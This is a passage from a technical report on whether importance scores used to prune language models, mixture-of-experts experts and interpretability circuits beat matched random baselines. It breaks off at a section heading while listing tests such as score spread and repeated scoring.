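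Lele, Chavan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Value of Training-Free Structured Pruning of LLMs*, raise the same concern about pruning without retraining. Performance hardly drops on some tasks but falls severely on others even when a small share of the model is removed, so results on selected benchmarks overstate how well pruning works. They also find that removing layers usually preserves performance better than removing channels and other narrower units. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite for models that handle images and text. When 15% of a model called Bunny was removed, pruning narrower units gave better results than pruning layers, by 2.2% overall and by 31.5% on tasks with free-form answers. Two pruned models that score equally on multiple-choice questions may therefore differ greatly in the text they generate.

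The perplexity score may lose to the rule because it measures the effect of removing one layer at a time, while the experiment removed a quarter of the layers together. Such measurements can quickly become misleading. When Koltcov and colleagues removed layer 5 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, BLEU was unchanged and the share of correct solutions fell from 80% to 74%. Removing layer 17 as well, the next choice by nearly the same measure, lowered the share to 26%. Removing layers 15 and 17 instead, the choice by block influence, left only 6%.

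The Taylor and block-influence scores may also have been unreliable. Lu and colleagues computed them from ten text samples of at most 128 tokens each, and report that the number of samples affects how well such methods work.

### How experts share the work

In a mixture-of-experts model, many small feed-forward blocks, the experts, take the place of a single large one. A router rates all the experts for each word, selects the $K$ with the highest ratings, and turns those ratings into weights $g_k$ that add up to one. The layer's output is

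$$h(x) = \sum_{k \in T(x)} g_k(x)\, f_k(x)$$

where $T(x)$ is the set of selected experts and $f_k(x)$ is the output of expert $k$. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers and uses eight per word, plus one that is always on. If pruning removes one of the eight, the router selects the expert with the next-highest rating. The damage therefore depends on how well the replacement does the job.

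The simplest importance score is how often the router selects an expert. Training pushes this score towards flatness. A router that always favoured the same few experts would leave the rest with little to learn from, so developers add a load-balancing loss that penalises uneven use. An early version, from 2017, penalises the squared coefficient of variation (CV) of the experts' usage:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{CV}^2$$

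where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training brought the CV to zero, each of the 256 experts would handle one word in 32, and a ranking by frequency would be arbitrary.

Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, note that experts are still used very unevenly in practice. The balancing penalty competes with the task loss, which may favour specialisation. Experts can also be used evenly across the whole mix of training text but unevenly on one kind of text, such as code.

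If all experts were used almost equally often, small differences in usage would still be measurable. Over three million tokens, chance alone would give the usage frequencies a coefficient of variation (CV) of only about 0.3%, treating the tokens as independent. Differences of 1% between experts would therefore be quite repeatable, but they would be a poor reason to prefer one expert to another.

Uneven usage doesn't make frequency a good score either, because frequency ignores what the expert contributes. REAP, a leading score for experts, averages the weighted size of the output over the set $\mathcal{X}_k$ of tokens that use expert $k$:

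$$S_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}_k|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}_k} g_k(x)\,\lVert f_k(x)\rVert$$

A variant called MAN leaves out the router's weight $g_k$. Tseng and colleagues compared five methods in 54 combinations of model, calibration data, pruning share and benchmark. Frequency came last in 43 of them. If the five methods were equally good, each would come last in about 11. Random pruning was not among the five, so these results show that frequency is a worse score than the others, but not whether it is better than chance.

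Their own method, HOPE, also considers which experts work together. It chooses the set to remove by minimising

$$p^{\top} F p$$

where $p_k$ is 1 if expert $k$ goes and 0 if it stays, and $F_{ij}$ measures the joint contribution of experts $i$ and $j$ when the router selects both. The diagonal of $F$ closely reproduces the REAP ranking. In one model, GLM-4.5-Air, the other entries averaged a third of the size of the diagonal ones, so the interactions were substantial. HOPE's advantage was largest with 40% to 50% of the experts removed. At those shares, it beat REAP in every test on a benchmark of agentic coding, by 2.8% on average.

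### Where expert scores beat chance

*Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) includes the random control that the HOPE experiments lack. Jha pruned experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B using calibration text that was mostly code, and did not retrain the models in the comparisons below. Every method removed the same number of experts from each layer, so random pruning is again a matched control.

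Besides REAP and MAN, Jha tested routing mass and a contrastive score. Routing mass is the total weight that the router gives an expert. The contrastive score is the ratio of an expert's contribution on coding text to its contribution on general text. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming tasks. "Collapse" means that the model could not complete the code evaluation.

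| How experts were chosen | Qwen, half kept | Qwen, quarter kept | Gemma, half kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAP | 89.6 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| MAN | 88.4 | 72.0 | 61.0 |
| Routing mass | 87.2 | Collapse | 89.0 |
| Contrastive | 20.1 | Collapse | 64.0 |
| Random (one draw) | 31.1 | Collapse | 9.1 |
| Intact model | 89.0 | 89.0 | 92.7 |

With half the experts kept, REAP, MAN and routing mass all clearly beat random pruning. Three random draws averaged 26.8% on Qwen (standard deviation 4.6 points) and 14.2% on Gemma (standard deviation 12.1 points). The lowest result among the three importance scores is 60 points above the random average on Qwen and 47 points above it on Gemma. Three draws are few, but gaps this large leave little doubt.

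The Qwen model also matches its intact version after REAP removes a quarter of the experts. Jha reports random pruning only for larger shares, so it is unclear whether the ranking matters when a quarter are removed.

The contrastive score does no better than random pruning on Qwen. Jha explains that it favours specialists, so pruning by it removes experts needed for every kind of text, including those that handle syntax and formatting. A score can thus identify a real difference between experts and still be a poor basis for choosing which ones to prune.

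The best score also depends on the model. On Gemma, routing mass beats REAP by 12.8 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.9). On Qwen, REAP is slightly ahead when half the experts are kept, and performance with routing mass collapses when a quarter are kept. Beating random pruning on one model is therefore not enough reason to trust a score on another.

Perplexity would have led to the wrong conclusion on Qwen. The randomly pruned model that solved 31.1% of the problems had a perplexity of 4.82 on code, compared with 5.38 for the intact model and 5.49 for the REAP-pruned model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each next word after correct text, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. When it writes freely, these mistakes compound and it falls into repetition. In the Llama-3.1-8B experiment, by contrast, perplexity separated models that were all useless on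 the question sets.

Jha also tried to measure the experts' importance directly. In each of 2,000 pairs of runs, both on the same text, one run switched off a random half of the experts and the other switched off the rest. Averaging the differences in loss gave each expert an importance score, but the scores from two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.05. The top 64 experts from each half of the data had 16.7 in common, compared with 16 expected by chance. The model that kept the highest-scoring experts produced degenerate text.

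By the Spearman–Brown formula, each measurement would need about 19,000 pairs of runs for two repeated measurements to correlate at 0.5. Even then, the ranking might not be useful, because the ablation effects are measured with the same next-word loss by which a random half of Qwen's experts looked better than the whole set.

### What disagreement between scores shows

On Gemma, REAP and routing mass agreed on only 52% of the experts they kept, while two random halves would agree on 50%. Both rankings far outperform random pruning, so neither appears to be arbitrary.

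Two scores can disagree this much and both be informative. If two scores have no correlation with each other, their correlations $r_1$ and $r_2$ with the true damage must satisfy

$$r_1^2 + r_2^2 \le 1$$

so both correlations can be as high as 0.71. Complete disagreement rules out two nearly perfect scores, but not two fairly good ones.

Another possible explanation for the results is that both scores agree on a small core of critical experts. If both kept the same five critical experts in each Gemma layer and chose the other 59 at random from the remaining 123, they would agree on an average of 5 + 59²/123 = 33.3 of 64 experts, or 52%. A random half would keep all five critical experts in a given layer only about 3% of the time. Two scores can therefore agree on the experts that matter most even when their overall overlap is barely above chance.

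Different choices may also work equally well because the components can substitute for one another. *DRPruning* (2024) found that its pruning decisions varied considerably between random seeds, more for neurons than for layers, but perplexity did not differ significantly. The masks designed by Koltcov and colleagues' agent differed even more. One removed 15% of the neurons and another 12.5%, with only 86 neurons in common, whereas random masks of those sizes would share about 4,700. The model still solved 84% and 86% of the equations, compared with 88% when intact. The overlap was so small because one mask removed neurons mostly from the last layers and the other almost entirely from the first six. Comparing these masks therefore provides little evidence about whether the scores would rank neurons within a layer differently.

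In other cases, the choice of components affects the result. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models*, built ordinary feed-forward blocks from eight of the 128 experts in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, then retrained the resulting model to imitate the original. Three frequency-based scores produced nearly the same selection of experts. The best method combines the router's confidence and the size of the output with a preference for experts that differ from one another. At most 8% of its selection overlapped with theirs, compared with about 6% expected by chance. After retraining, average accuracy was 42.6% for the best method and 36.9% for the worst of the frequency-based scores.

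This gap shows that the choice of experts mattered even after retraining, but not whether the frequency-based scores were better than chance. Kim and colleagues include a random baseline, which reached 32.7%, but it fills the feed-forward blocks with new random weights instead of randomly chosen experts, so any eight trained experts might beat it.

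## Circuits in language models: comparison with random circuits of the same size

Weak random baselines are also a problem in research on circuits. Researchers usually find a circuit by pruning, which means removing connections from a language model until little is left beyond what a certain task needs.

The components here are edges. Every attention head and feed-forward block in a transformer takes as input the sum of the earlier parts' outputs, so an edge runs from each part to nearly every later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and Llama-3.2-1B has 386,713. Removing an edge means replacing the signal it carries with the signal from a corrupted prompt, in which the clue that determines the answer is different. On the two-name task, for example, the corrupted prompt has a new name where the original repeats one.

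### Edge attribution and faithfulness curves

The most direct method, ACDC, tries the edges one at a time and removes each one whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster, because it estimates all the effects together from gradients. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, describe it as a special case of a more accurate version with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which scores an edge by

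$$s_e = (a_e - a'_e)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_e}\bigg|_{x' + \frac{k}{m}(x-x')}$$

Here $a_e$ and $a'_e$ are the edge's signals on the original and the corrupted prompt, $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts as model inputs, and $M$ measures performance, such as the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. The sum averages the gradient over $m$ steps between the prompts. With $m = 1$ the formula gives plain EAP, a first-order Taylor score with the corrupted signal in place of zero. A positive score means the edge helps the model with the task.

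Plain EAP's scores predict measured effects only moderately well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites an $R^2$ of about 0.27 between the two on one task, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52.

The usual test of a finished circuit $C$ is its faithfulness:

$$f(C) = \frac{M(C) - M(\varnothing)}{M(G) - M(\varnothing)}$$

where $G$ is the intact model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge corrupted. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 performs as well as the intact model. Values above 1 are possible, because some edges work against the right answer and a circuit can leave them out.

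A plot of faithfulness against the number of edges kept is a pruning curve with the horizontal axis reversed. A circuit with 5% of the edges is the model with the other 95% removed, so circuit studies work in the range where random pruning does worst.

### 75 circuits against random edges

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which the model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors, and the first five words again, and then has to produce the sixth. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used words from four frequency bands plus a mixed control, and drew three fresh samples for each, which gave 75 circuits in total. They compared each circuit with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit outperformed all 100.

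If a circuit were no better than a random set, it would have a 1 in 101 chance of beating all 100 random sets, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But the test is easy to pass, because Bayat Makou and colleagues drew the random sets from the whole graph without requiring the edges to connect.

The following rough estimates of how much this matters are original to this report. The circuit used to set the threshold for Pythia-1.4B has 2,097 of the model's 80,581 edges, or 2.6%. If a random set keeps each edge with that probability, then on average fewer than 8 of the 102 heads and feed-forward blocks in the first six layers still have a route from the input, and at most about 50 of the 204 in the first twelve do. The rest produce the same output as on the corrupted prompt, so keeping their outgoing edges has no effect. Most components in the later layers keep a route, but rarely one that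 the task uses. A particular two-edge route, from the input through one head to the output, has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of surviving. A method that found even a few of the working routes would probably beat every random set.

Random circuits are somewhat harder to outperform in Pythia-70M, where the circuits keep about 31% of the edges and random sets of that size are much better connected.

A percentile also doesn't measure how good a circuit is. The table compares each of ACDC's circuits with an equal number of the edges that EAP-IG ranks highest. Accuracy is the percentage of sequences continued correctly, measured on the kind of words used to find the circuit. The intact Pythia-70M gets 30% to 67% right, depending on the words, and the larger models get at least 93%.

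| Model | Edges kept by ACDC | Accuracy, ACDC | Accuracy, EAP-IG at the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 42 | 24 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 92 | 15 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 96 | 9 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 93 | 6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 88 | 2 |

If the random sets get nothing right, even the circuit with 2% accuracy would be at the 100th percentile. Bayat Makou and colleagues also attribute EAP-IG's poor results to a lack of connection, since choosing the top edges one by one can leave them without a connected path. The poor results would then be partly due to how the edges were selected rather than to the scores. Other studies build the circuit backwards from the output, adding only edges that lead to a part already included.

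Some circuits do no better than random circuits of the same size, even though this is a weak test. Wu and Barez looked for circuits that explain a Llama-3.2-1B model's answer to a single astronomy exam question. On average, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, or 25.9% of the total, to beat random selection. They attribute this to noisy gradients and interactions between edges, because a method that takes the best of several candidate circuits recovered about 60% of the model's performance on exam questions with only 1.3% of the edges. A fair random control for that method would also take the best of several random circuits.

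### Stronger controls

A better random control would use connected circuits. These could be built by drawing random routes from the input to the output until they contain as many edges as the original circuit, while matching its number of edges between each pair of layers. The 100 random sets were neither connected nor matched by layer, so it is unclear how much of the circuits' advantage over them comes from being connected.

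Bayat Makou and colleagues ran one test in which random edges had something to connect to, a core of edges that ACDC had selected under all five conditions. The core alone recovered between 14% and 71% of the full circuit's accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. Adding the edges that ACDC had selected under only one condition raised accuracy by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 to 3 points.

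The selected edges are clearly better than random ones, but they are replaceable. In the four larger models, a core of edges selected under at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit, and adding the edges found under only one condition then made almost no difference. An edge's importance depends on which other edges are already in the circuit, as it did for the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

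Another control replaces a random part of a known circuit with other components, keeping the circuit the same size. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on published circuits and on small models whose mechanism is known. They replaced between one component and 75% of the circuit, with 30 random versions of each edit. On average, circuits reproduced the model's answers less well as more components were replaced. This is better evidence for the original components than a comparison with wholly random edges, because the lightly edited circuits still work.

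Circuits for other tasks are also a good control, because they are the same size and are found by the same method. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the edges of Llama-3.1-8B for each of four tasks: adding two numbers, recalling which object is in which box, the two-name task, and continuing a repeated sequence. The table gives the faithfulness of each circuit on each task.

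| Circuit found on | Tested on addition | Tested on boxes | Tested on two names | Tested on sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Two names | 0.15 | 0.29 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| Sequences | 0.55 | −0.12 | 0.27 | 0.74 |

On each task, the task's own circuit beats the circuits from the other three tasks, averaging 0.83 against 0.21, so the edges evidently carry information about the task. But some of those other circuits get halfway, so a good deal of a circuit's advantage over random edges would not be specific to its task.

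Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, got a less favourable result when they removed circuits instead of keeping them. Across six tasks and five models, removing a task's own circuit of heads and feed-forward blocks lowered accuracy by about as much as removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their task, but they varied more within a task.

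The two studies don't necessarily conflict. If every task needs the same early feed-forward block, and every circuit contains it, then removing any circuit ruins every task. Keeping only another task's circuit still fails, because the rest of what the task needs is missing. Removing a head also cuts all its edges, including those the circuit never used. Treating parts as whole units, rather than selecting individual edges, also makes circuits look better in tests that keep them. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept all the outgoing edges of every part in the core, instead of only the selected ones, the core's accuracy rose by 22 to 85 points.

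### Do the same edges come out twice?

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed EAP-IG scores on 10 samples of prompts from the same task. In GPT-2 on the two-name task, 9.1% of the edges had a positive score on some samples and a negative one on others, as did 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. These edges seem to help or hurt depending on the sample. The other edges aren't necessarily reliable either, since an edge can keep its sign and still move thousands of places in the ranking.

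To filter out unstable edges, Nikankin and colleagues drew $\tau = 10$ bootstrap samples, which are samples of the original size drawn from the prompts with replacement. They computed each edge's mean score $\mu_e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$ across the samples, and kept the edge only if the interval

$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

lay wholly on one side of a threshold.

The filter is much more lenient than its nominal 95% confidence suggests. The standard deviation across bootstrap samples is already an estimate of the score's standard error. Dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ makes the interval about three times too narrow, and drawing more bootstrap samples would narrow it further without adding any data. With a threshold of zero, an edge passes if its mean is more than 0.62 standard errors from zero. More than half of the edges with no true effect would do that by chance,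 instead of the intended 5%. (This objection is original to this report.)

The next table shows how the filter changed the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better, and the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better. The results come from the validation data.

| Model and task | Area under curve, unfiltered | Filtered | Distance from 1, unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
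| GPT-2, two names | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5, two names | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2, two names | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2, science questions | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

The filter improves the area under the curve in all six cases, but an area well above 1 means the circuit outperforms the intact model, which is an odd goal for an explanation. On the second measure, which rewards matching the model, the filter worsens the results in four of the six cases. Perhaps many edges with small, uncertain scores matter together, even though no single score can be distinguished from zero.

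Nikankin and colleagues also replaced the usual edge-by-edge selection with an optimiser that finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score. In early experiments, this raised the total score significantly but hardly improved faithfulness. They infer that the scores differ from the edges' true importance. Interactions between edges would produce the same result, because adding up scores ignores them.

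### Three sources of variance

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three sources of variance: new samples of prompts, rephrased prompts, and differences between individual prompts. Only the variance from new samples is plain measurement noise.

For new samples, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from the same task, found a circuit on each, and measured the overlap between every two circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. They also propose a new score, CEAP. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an edge's signal. CEAP goes step by step and multiplies each gradient by the change in that step:

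$$s_e = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a_e}\,\bigl(a_e^{k+1} - a_e^{k}\bigr)$$

Suppose an edge's signal changes by 1 in the first of ten steps, where the gradient is 1, and then stays constant while the gradient is zero. CEAP scores this edge 1 and EAP-IG scores it 0.1. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP correctly ranks edges by the size of their effects when those effects add up, and that EAP-IG may not. In their experiments, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, at similar faithfulness.

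ACDC's circuits vary between samples too. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits from two samples with words of the same frequency and found an average Jaccard index of 0.79 in Pythia-70M and 0.39 in Pythia-1.4B. Two random sets of edges of the same size would have an index of about 0.18 in the smaller model and 0.01 in the larger. The agreement is far above chance in both models, but in the larger one two circuits share only a little over half of their edges.

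These differences barely affected performance. A circuit from one sample was 99.0% to 101.7% as accurate on another sample as on its own, depending on the model. As with the heads of BERT, there is a stable group of edges at the top. Between 57% and 82% of the core edges appeared in all three samples, while about 90% of the edges found under a single condition appeared only once. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend doing several runs and keeping the edges that most of them select.

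More runs don't remove the differences that come from rephrasing a prompt. Wu and colleagues found circuits for 1,000 single prompts that test whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. Averaging the scores over both templates would give a stable ranking, but one that mixes two different groups of circuits.

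Such a mixture can appear to be a good circuit. Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on a data set that was half addition and half boxes. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, although the separate circuits for the two tasks are useless for each other's task. With plain EAP, though, the mixed circuit reached 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes.

They also tested 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. They counted a transfer as failed only if the other variant's circuit was less faithful than the variant's own by more than a noise floor, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts. The median floor was 5.6 points of faithfulness. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one in 86, and neither in 7. The floor doesn't include the variation from finding each circuit on a different sample, so some of the failures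 may be noise.

Wu and colleagues consider variance between single prompts mostly harmless. The formula for faithfulness divides by the size of the model's own behaviour, so a prompt where the clue hardly changes the model's output can produce an extreme value. Wu and Barez give an example in which the intact model scored −0.04, the corrupted prompt −0.16 and the circuit 0.10. The circuit's score is only 0.14 away from the intact model's, but its faithfulness is 2.15.

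### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

All of these tests assume that the more faithful of two circuits is the better one. Geng and colleagues checked this for pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the model's. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model. They counted a pair as misranked if the more faithful circuit agreed with the model less often.

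Ranking circuits by faithfulness put 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs in the wrong order among circuits found by four automatic methods, including ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG, depending on the method. An uninformative measure would misrank about half. If ties are rare, these rates correspond to a Kendall correlation of 0.51 to 0.74, so faithfulness is informative but does not reliably show which of two decent circuits is better.

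Some misranking is expected, because a small shift in probabilities can flip an answer and a large one can leave it unchanged. Small differences in agreement are also uncertain with 100 prompts. In the edited versions of published circuits, choosing by faithfulness lost only 1 to 4 points on average when the removed edges carried signals from other prompts, but 333 of those pairs had a loss of at least 5 points.

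The results were far worse when Geng and colleagues replaced the removed signals with zeros in the faithfulness test. On a task about comparing years, the misranking rate for edited circuits rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, no better than chance, and the average loss was 26 points. They attribute this to the change in the signals that the remaining parts receive. A circuit can score well because it works with the artificial signals, even if the intact model doesn't use it. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 misrankings, though they had selected those 100 from the persistent cases.

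Beating 100 random edge sets doesn't establish that a circuit consists of the right components, because both circuits in a misranked pair could easily do so. In one of the models with known mechanisms, with zeros as replacements, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 72% of the comparisons between the true circuit and a randomly edited one, and the higher-ranked circuit agreed with the model 61 points less often on average.

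## What the cases have in common and how to test a ranking

The table compares the six cases by what went wrong, which check revealed it and what had hidden it.

| Component | Score | Failure | Check that revealed it | What had hidden it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters in image networks | Weight norms | Flatness within wide layers | Coefficient of variation (CV) of the raw norms in each layer | Pooled or normalised scores; agreement between near-identical scores |
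| Channels, with retraining | Norms, activations, gradients | Unclear: most scores tied with random choice or did worse | Random pruning with equal layer shares | Retraining |
| Single weights before training | Magnitude, SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow | Low validity within layers | Shuffling within layers | Comparison with plain random pruning |
| Attention heads | Gradient score | Probably low reliability outside a small top group | New training seeds | Pruning curves without a random control |
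| Neurons, layers and experts in language models | Taylor, Wanda, REAP and others | None for the best scores; low validity for some; low reliability across kinds of text | Random pruning; a change of calibration text | Perplexity and BLEU; shares at which all methods look alike |
| Edges in circuits | ACDC, EAP-IG | None for whole circuits; low reliability for many single edges | Repeated extraction on new samples | Random circuits that were too easy to beat |

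Flat scores clearly explain the failure in only one row, and even there, pruning by norm beat random pruning in most layers of VGG-16. More often, the scores varied a lot, but the variation was noise or was only weakly related to the damage caused by removing a component.

In several cases, a few components stand out and the rest are nearly tied. *FAIR-Pruner* reports this pattern for Taylor scores in AlexNet and VGG-16, two image networks, and attributes it to limited data, noisy gradients and the many units whose removal has a similarly small effect.

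The cases differ most in how much was removed. Circuit studies discard up to 98% of the edges, where random selection fails, while some language-model studies remove 5% of the neurons, where it can appear to do little harm. The cases also differ in retraining, since networks pruned before training are trained in full afterwards, whereas most of the expert and circuit results involve no retraining. A tie between a ranking and random pruning in one setting is therefore weak evidence about the other.

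A study of layers can easily miss a weak ranking that a study of neurons would detect, because there are fewer layers than neurons. In the additive model, a ranking's lead over the average random mask, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the number of components. If a score correlates at 0.2 with the damage and pruning removes a quarter of the components, the lead is 0.8 standard deviations for 32 layers and about 10 for 5,000 neurons.

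### Seven tests, cheapest information first

The tests below start with the scores alone, because there is no point in pruning hundreds of networks to evaluate a ranking that changes with every new batch of data. The 144-head example illustrates three of the tests. Each score is the true drop in accuracy from removing that head, plus noise of 0.05 accuracy points. The true drops average 0.10 points, and pruning removes 36 heads. The numbers in the table are this report's own calculations.

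| | Flat case | Uneven case |
|---|---|---|
| CV of the true costs | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| CV of the scores | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Effective number of heads, from the true costs | 143 | 88 |
| Effective number of heads, from the scores | 114 | 76 |
| Correlation between two scorings | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Heads in both removed sets (9 expected by chance) | 9.6 | 22 |
| Points lost, lowest-scored heads removed | 3.51 | 0.50 |
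| Points lost, highest-scored heads removed | 3.69 | 6.70 |

### 1. Spread and the effective number of components

This test costs nothing once the scores exist. One computes the CV of the raw scores in each layer and, from it, the effective number of components:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i s_i)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2} = \frac{N}{1+\mathrm{CV}^2}$$

The effective number equals $N$ if all the scores are the same and 1 if only one component has a score above zero. Wang and colleagues, whose pruning rule keeps this many components, applied it to the 144 heads of GPT-2. Taylor scores gave 141.4 and weight norms 134.0, which correspond to CVs of 14% and 27%. Removing three heads by Taylor score raised perplexity from 34.86 to 35.20, and removing ten by weight norm raised it to 37.14. Perplexity rose sharply when they removed more, and they conclude that the effective number marks the boundary between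 effective and redundant heads. But they did not test random pruning, and with Taylor scores this even, removing three random heads might have worked just as well.

A small spread in the scores limits what the ranking could gain even if every score were correct, but a large spread may be only noise. In the flat case, noise lowers the effective number from 143 to 114, so the rule would remove 30 heads instead of one or two and lose about 2.9 points. Wang and colleagues also propose $N/N_{\text{eff}}$ as a measure of a scoring method's quality. By that measure, adding the noise would have improved the method from 1.01 to 1.26.

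Their results for language models contain a more striking example. Pruning single weights by magnitude, the rule removed 36.6% of the weights on average across seven LLaMA models. For weights drawn at random from a bell curve, the effective number is $2N/\pi$, so the rule would remove 36.3%. It would therefore remove nearly the same share from a network that had learned nothing. (This comparison is original to this report.)

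The CV also depends on how the score is built. Adding a constant to every score lowers the CV but doesn't change the order. A score that sums absolute values over many inputs, as this Taylor score does, may contain such a constant. Wang and colleagues handle negative scores by taking absolute values first, which makes a head whose removal helps look as important as one whose removal hurts.

### 2. Scoring twice

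The remedy for most of this is to compute the scores again on data that the first scoring didn't use, and to correlate the two rankings within each layer. It doubles the cost of scoring. If the data are scarce, one can split them in half, but then each half gives a noisier score than the full set would. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that:

$$\rho_{\text{full}} = \frac{2\rho_{\text{half}}}{1+\rho_{\text{half}}}$$

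*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses it to check whether particular exam questions reliably cause a language model to make errors when irrelevant text surrounds them. The lowest correlation between halves on one benchmark was 0.60, which the formula raises to 0.75.

The correlation also helps to interpret the spread. If the noise is independent between scorings, the CV of the true importances is roughly the CV of the scores times $\sqrt{\rho}$. In the 144-head example, this gives 0.51 × √0.038 = 0.10 in the flat case and 0.94 × √0.72 = 0.80 in the uneven one, which match the true values. In practice, a correlation measured on 144 heads has a standard error of about 0.08, so someone in the flat case could say only that the true CV is probably below 0.23, but that is still enough reason not to trust the 0.51.

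For pruning, it matters most whether both scorings would remove the same components. If each removes $m$ of $N$, every component in the first set has a chance of $m/N$ of being in the second, so the expected overlap by chance is

$$\frac{m^2}{N}$$

Two random selections of 36 heads from 144 share 9 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3. The overlap in the flat case (9.6) is therefore indistinguishable from chance, while the overlap in the uneven case (22) is far above it, although 14 of the 36 heads still change.

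An overlap is hard to judge without knowing what chance would give. In *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026), which prunes models of atoms, 14 of the 16 highest-ranked channels among 128 were the same before and after retraining. Chance would give 2. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains a model further so that a behaviour relies on a smaller circuit, and checks what share of that circuit's edges were already in the original model's circuit. The median was 100%, against 8% by chance. A difference in size between the two sets can also limit the overlap. One of the circuits below 100% had a share of only 57%, but it had 595 edges and the original circuit had 343, so the maximum was 58%.

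Chance overlap can also affect how much a pruning method removes. *FAIR-Pruner* uses one score to propose removals and a Taylor score to protect units. In each layer, it removes the largest number $m$ for which the $m$ proposed units and the $m$ most protected ones overlap by at most a share $\alpha$. If the two rankings were unrelated, the expected overlap in a layer of $J$ units would be a share $m/J$, so the method would still remove about a share $\alpha$ of the layer, even if both rankings were arbitrary.

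With more than two scorings, one can measure how much each component's rank varies. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* proposes a stability score for this, but the printed formula averages the signed differences between a component's ranks and its mean rank. Those differences always cancel, so every component would score zero. Averaging their absolute values would work.

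Using more data can raise a low correlation between scorings, but in the flat case it may be better to stop. Reaching the uneven case's correlation of 0.72 would take 64 times as much data, and the ranking would then save 0.39 points.

Scoring twice doesn't detect bias. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) show this in *PAC-CF* for a different kind of pruning, in which a language model searches for a solution step by step, scores the candidate next steps and drops the low-scoring ones. They tested it on 24 route-planning problems with 50 cities, whose shortest routes they had computed. The table compares one scoring per candidate with the average of 16. "Hard" steps are those where the right next city is not the nearest one.

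| | Other steps, 1 scoring | Other steps, 16 scorings | Hard steps, 1 scoring | Hard steps, 16 scorings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the right city | 4.64 | 4.58 | 5.11 | 5.11 |
| Its average score deficit to the leader | 16.7 | 9.5 | 20.5 | 12.3 |
| Right city dropped when keeping four | 54.2% | 52.1% | 57.5% | 64.4% |

Averaging made the score differences much smaller, so it removed noise, but it hardly raised the right city's rank. At the hard steps, the right city fell outside the top four more often than without averaging.

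The second scoring should also vary whatever the claim is meant to generalize across. A claim about language in general needs a second scoring on a different kind of text, because neuron rankings that barely changed on new Wikipedia text changed considerably on newspaper text.

### 3. The score gap at the cut-off

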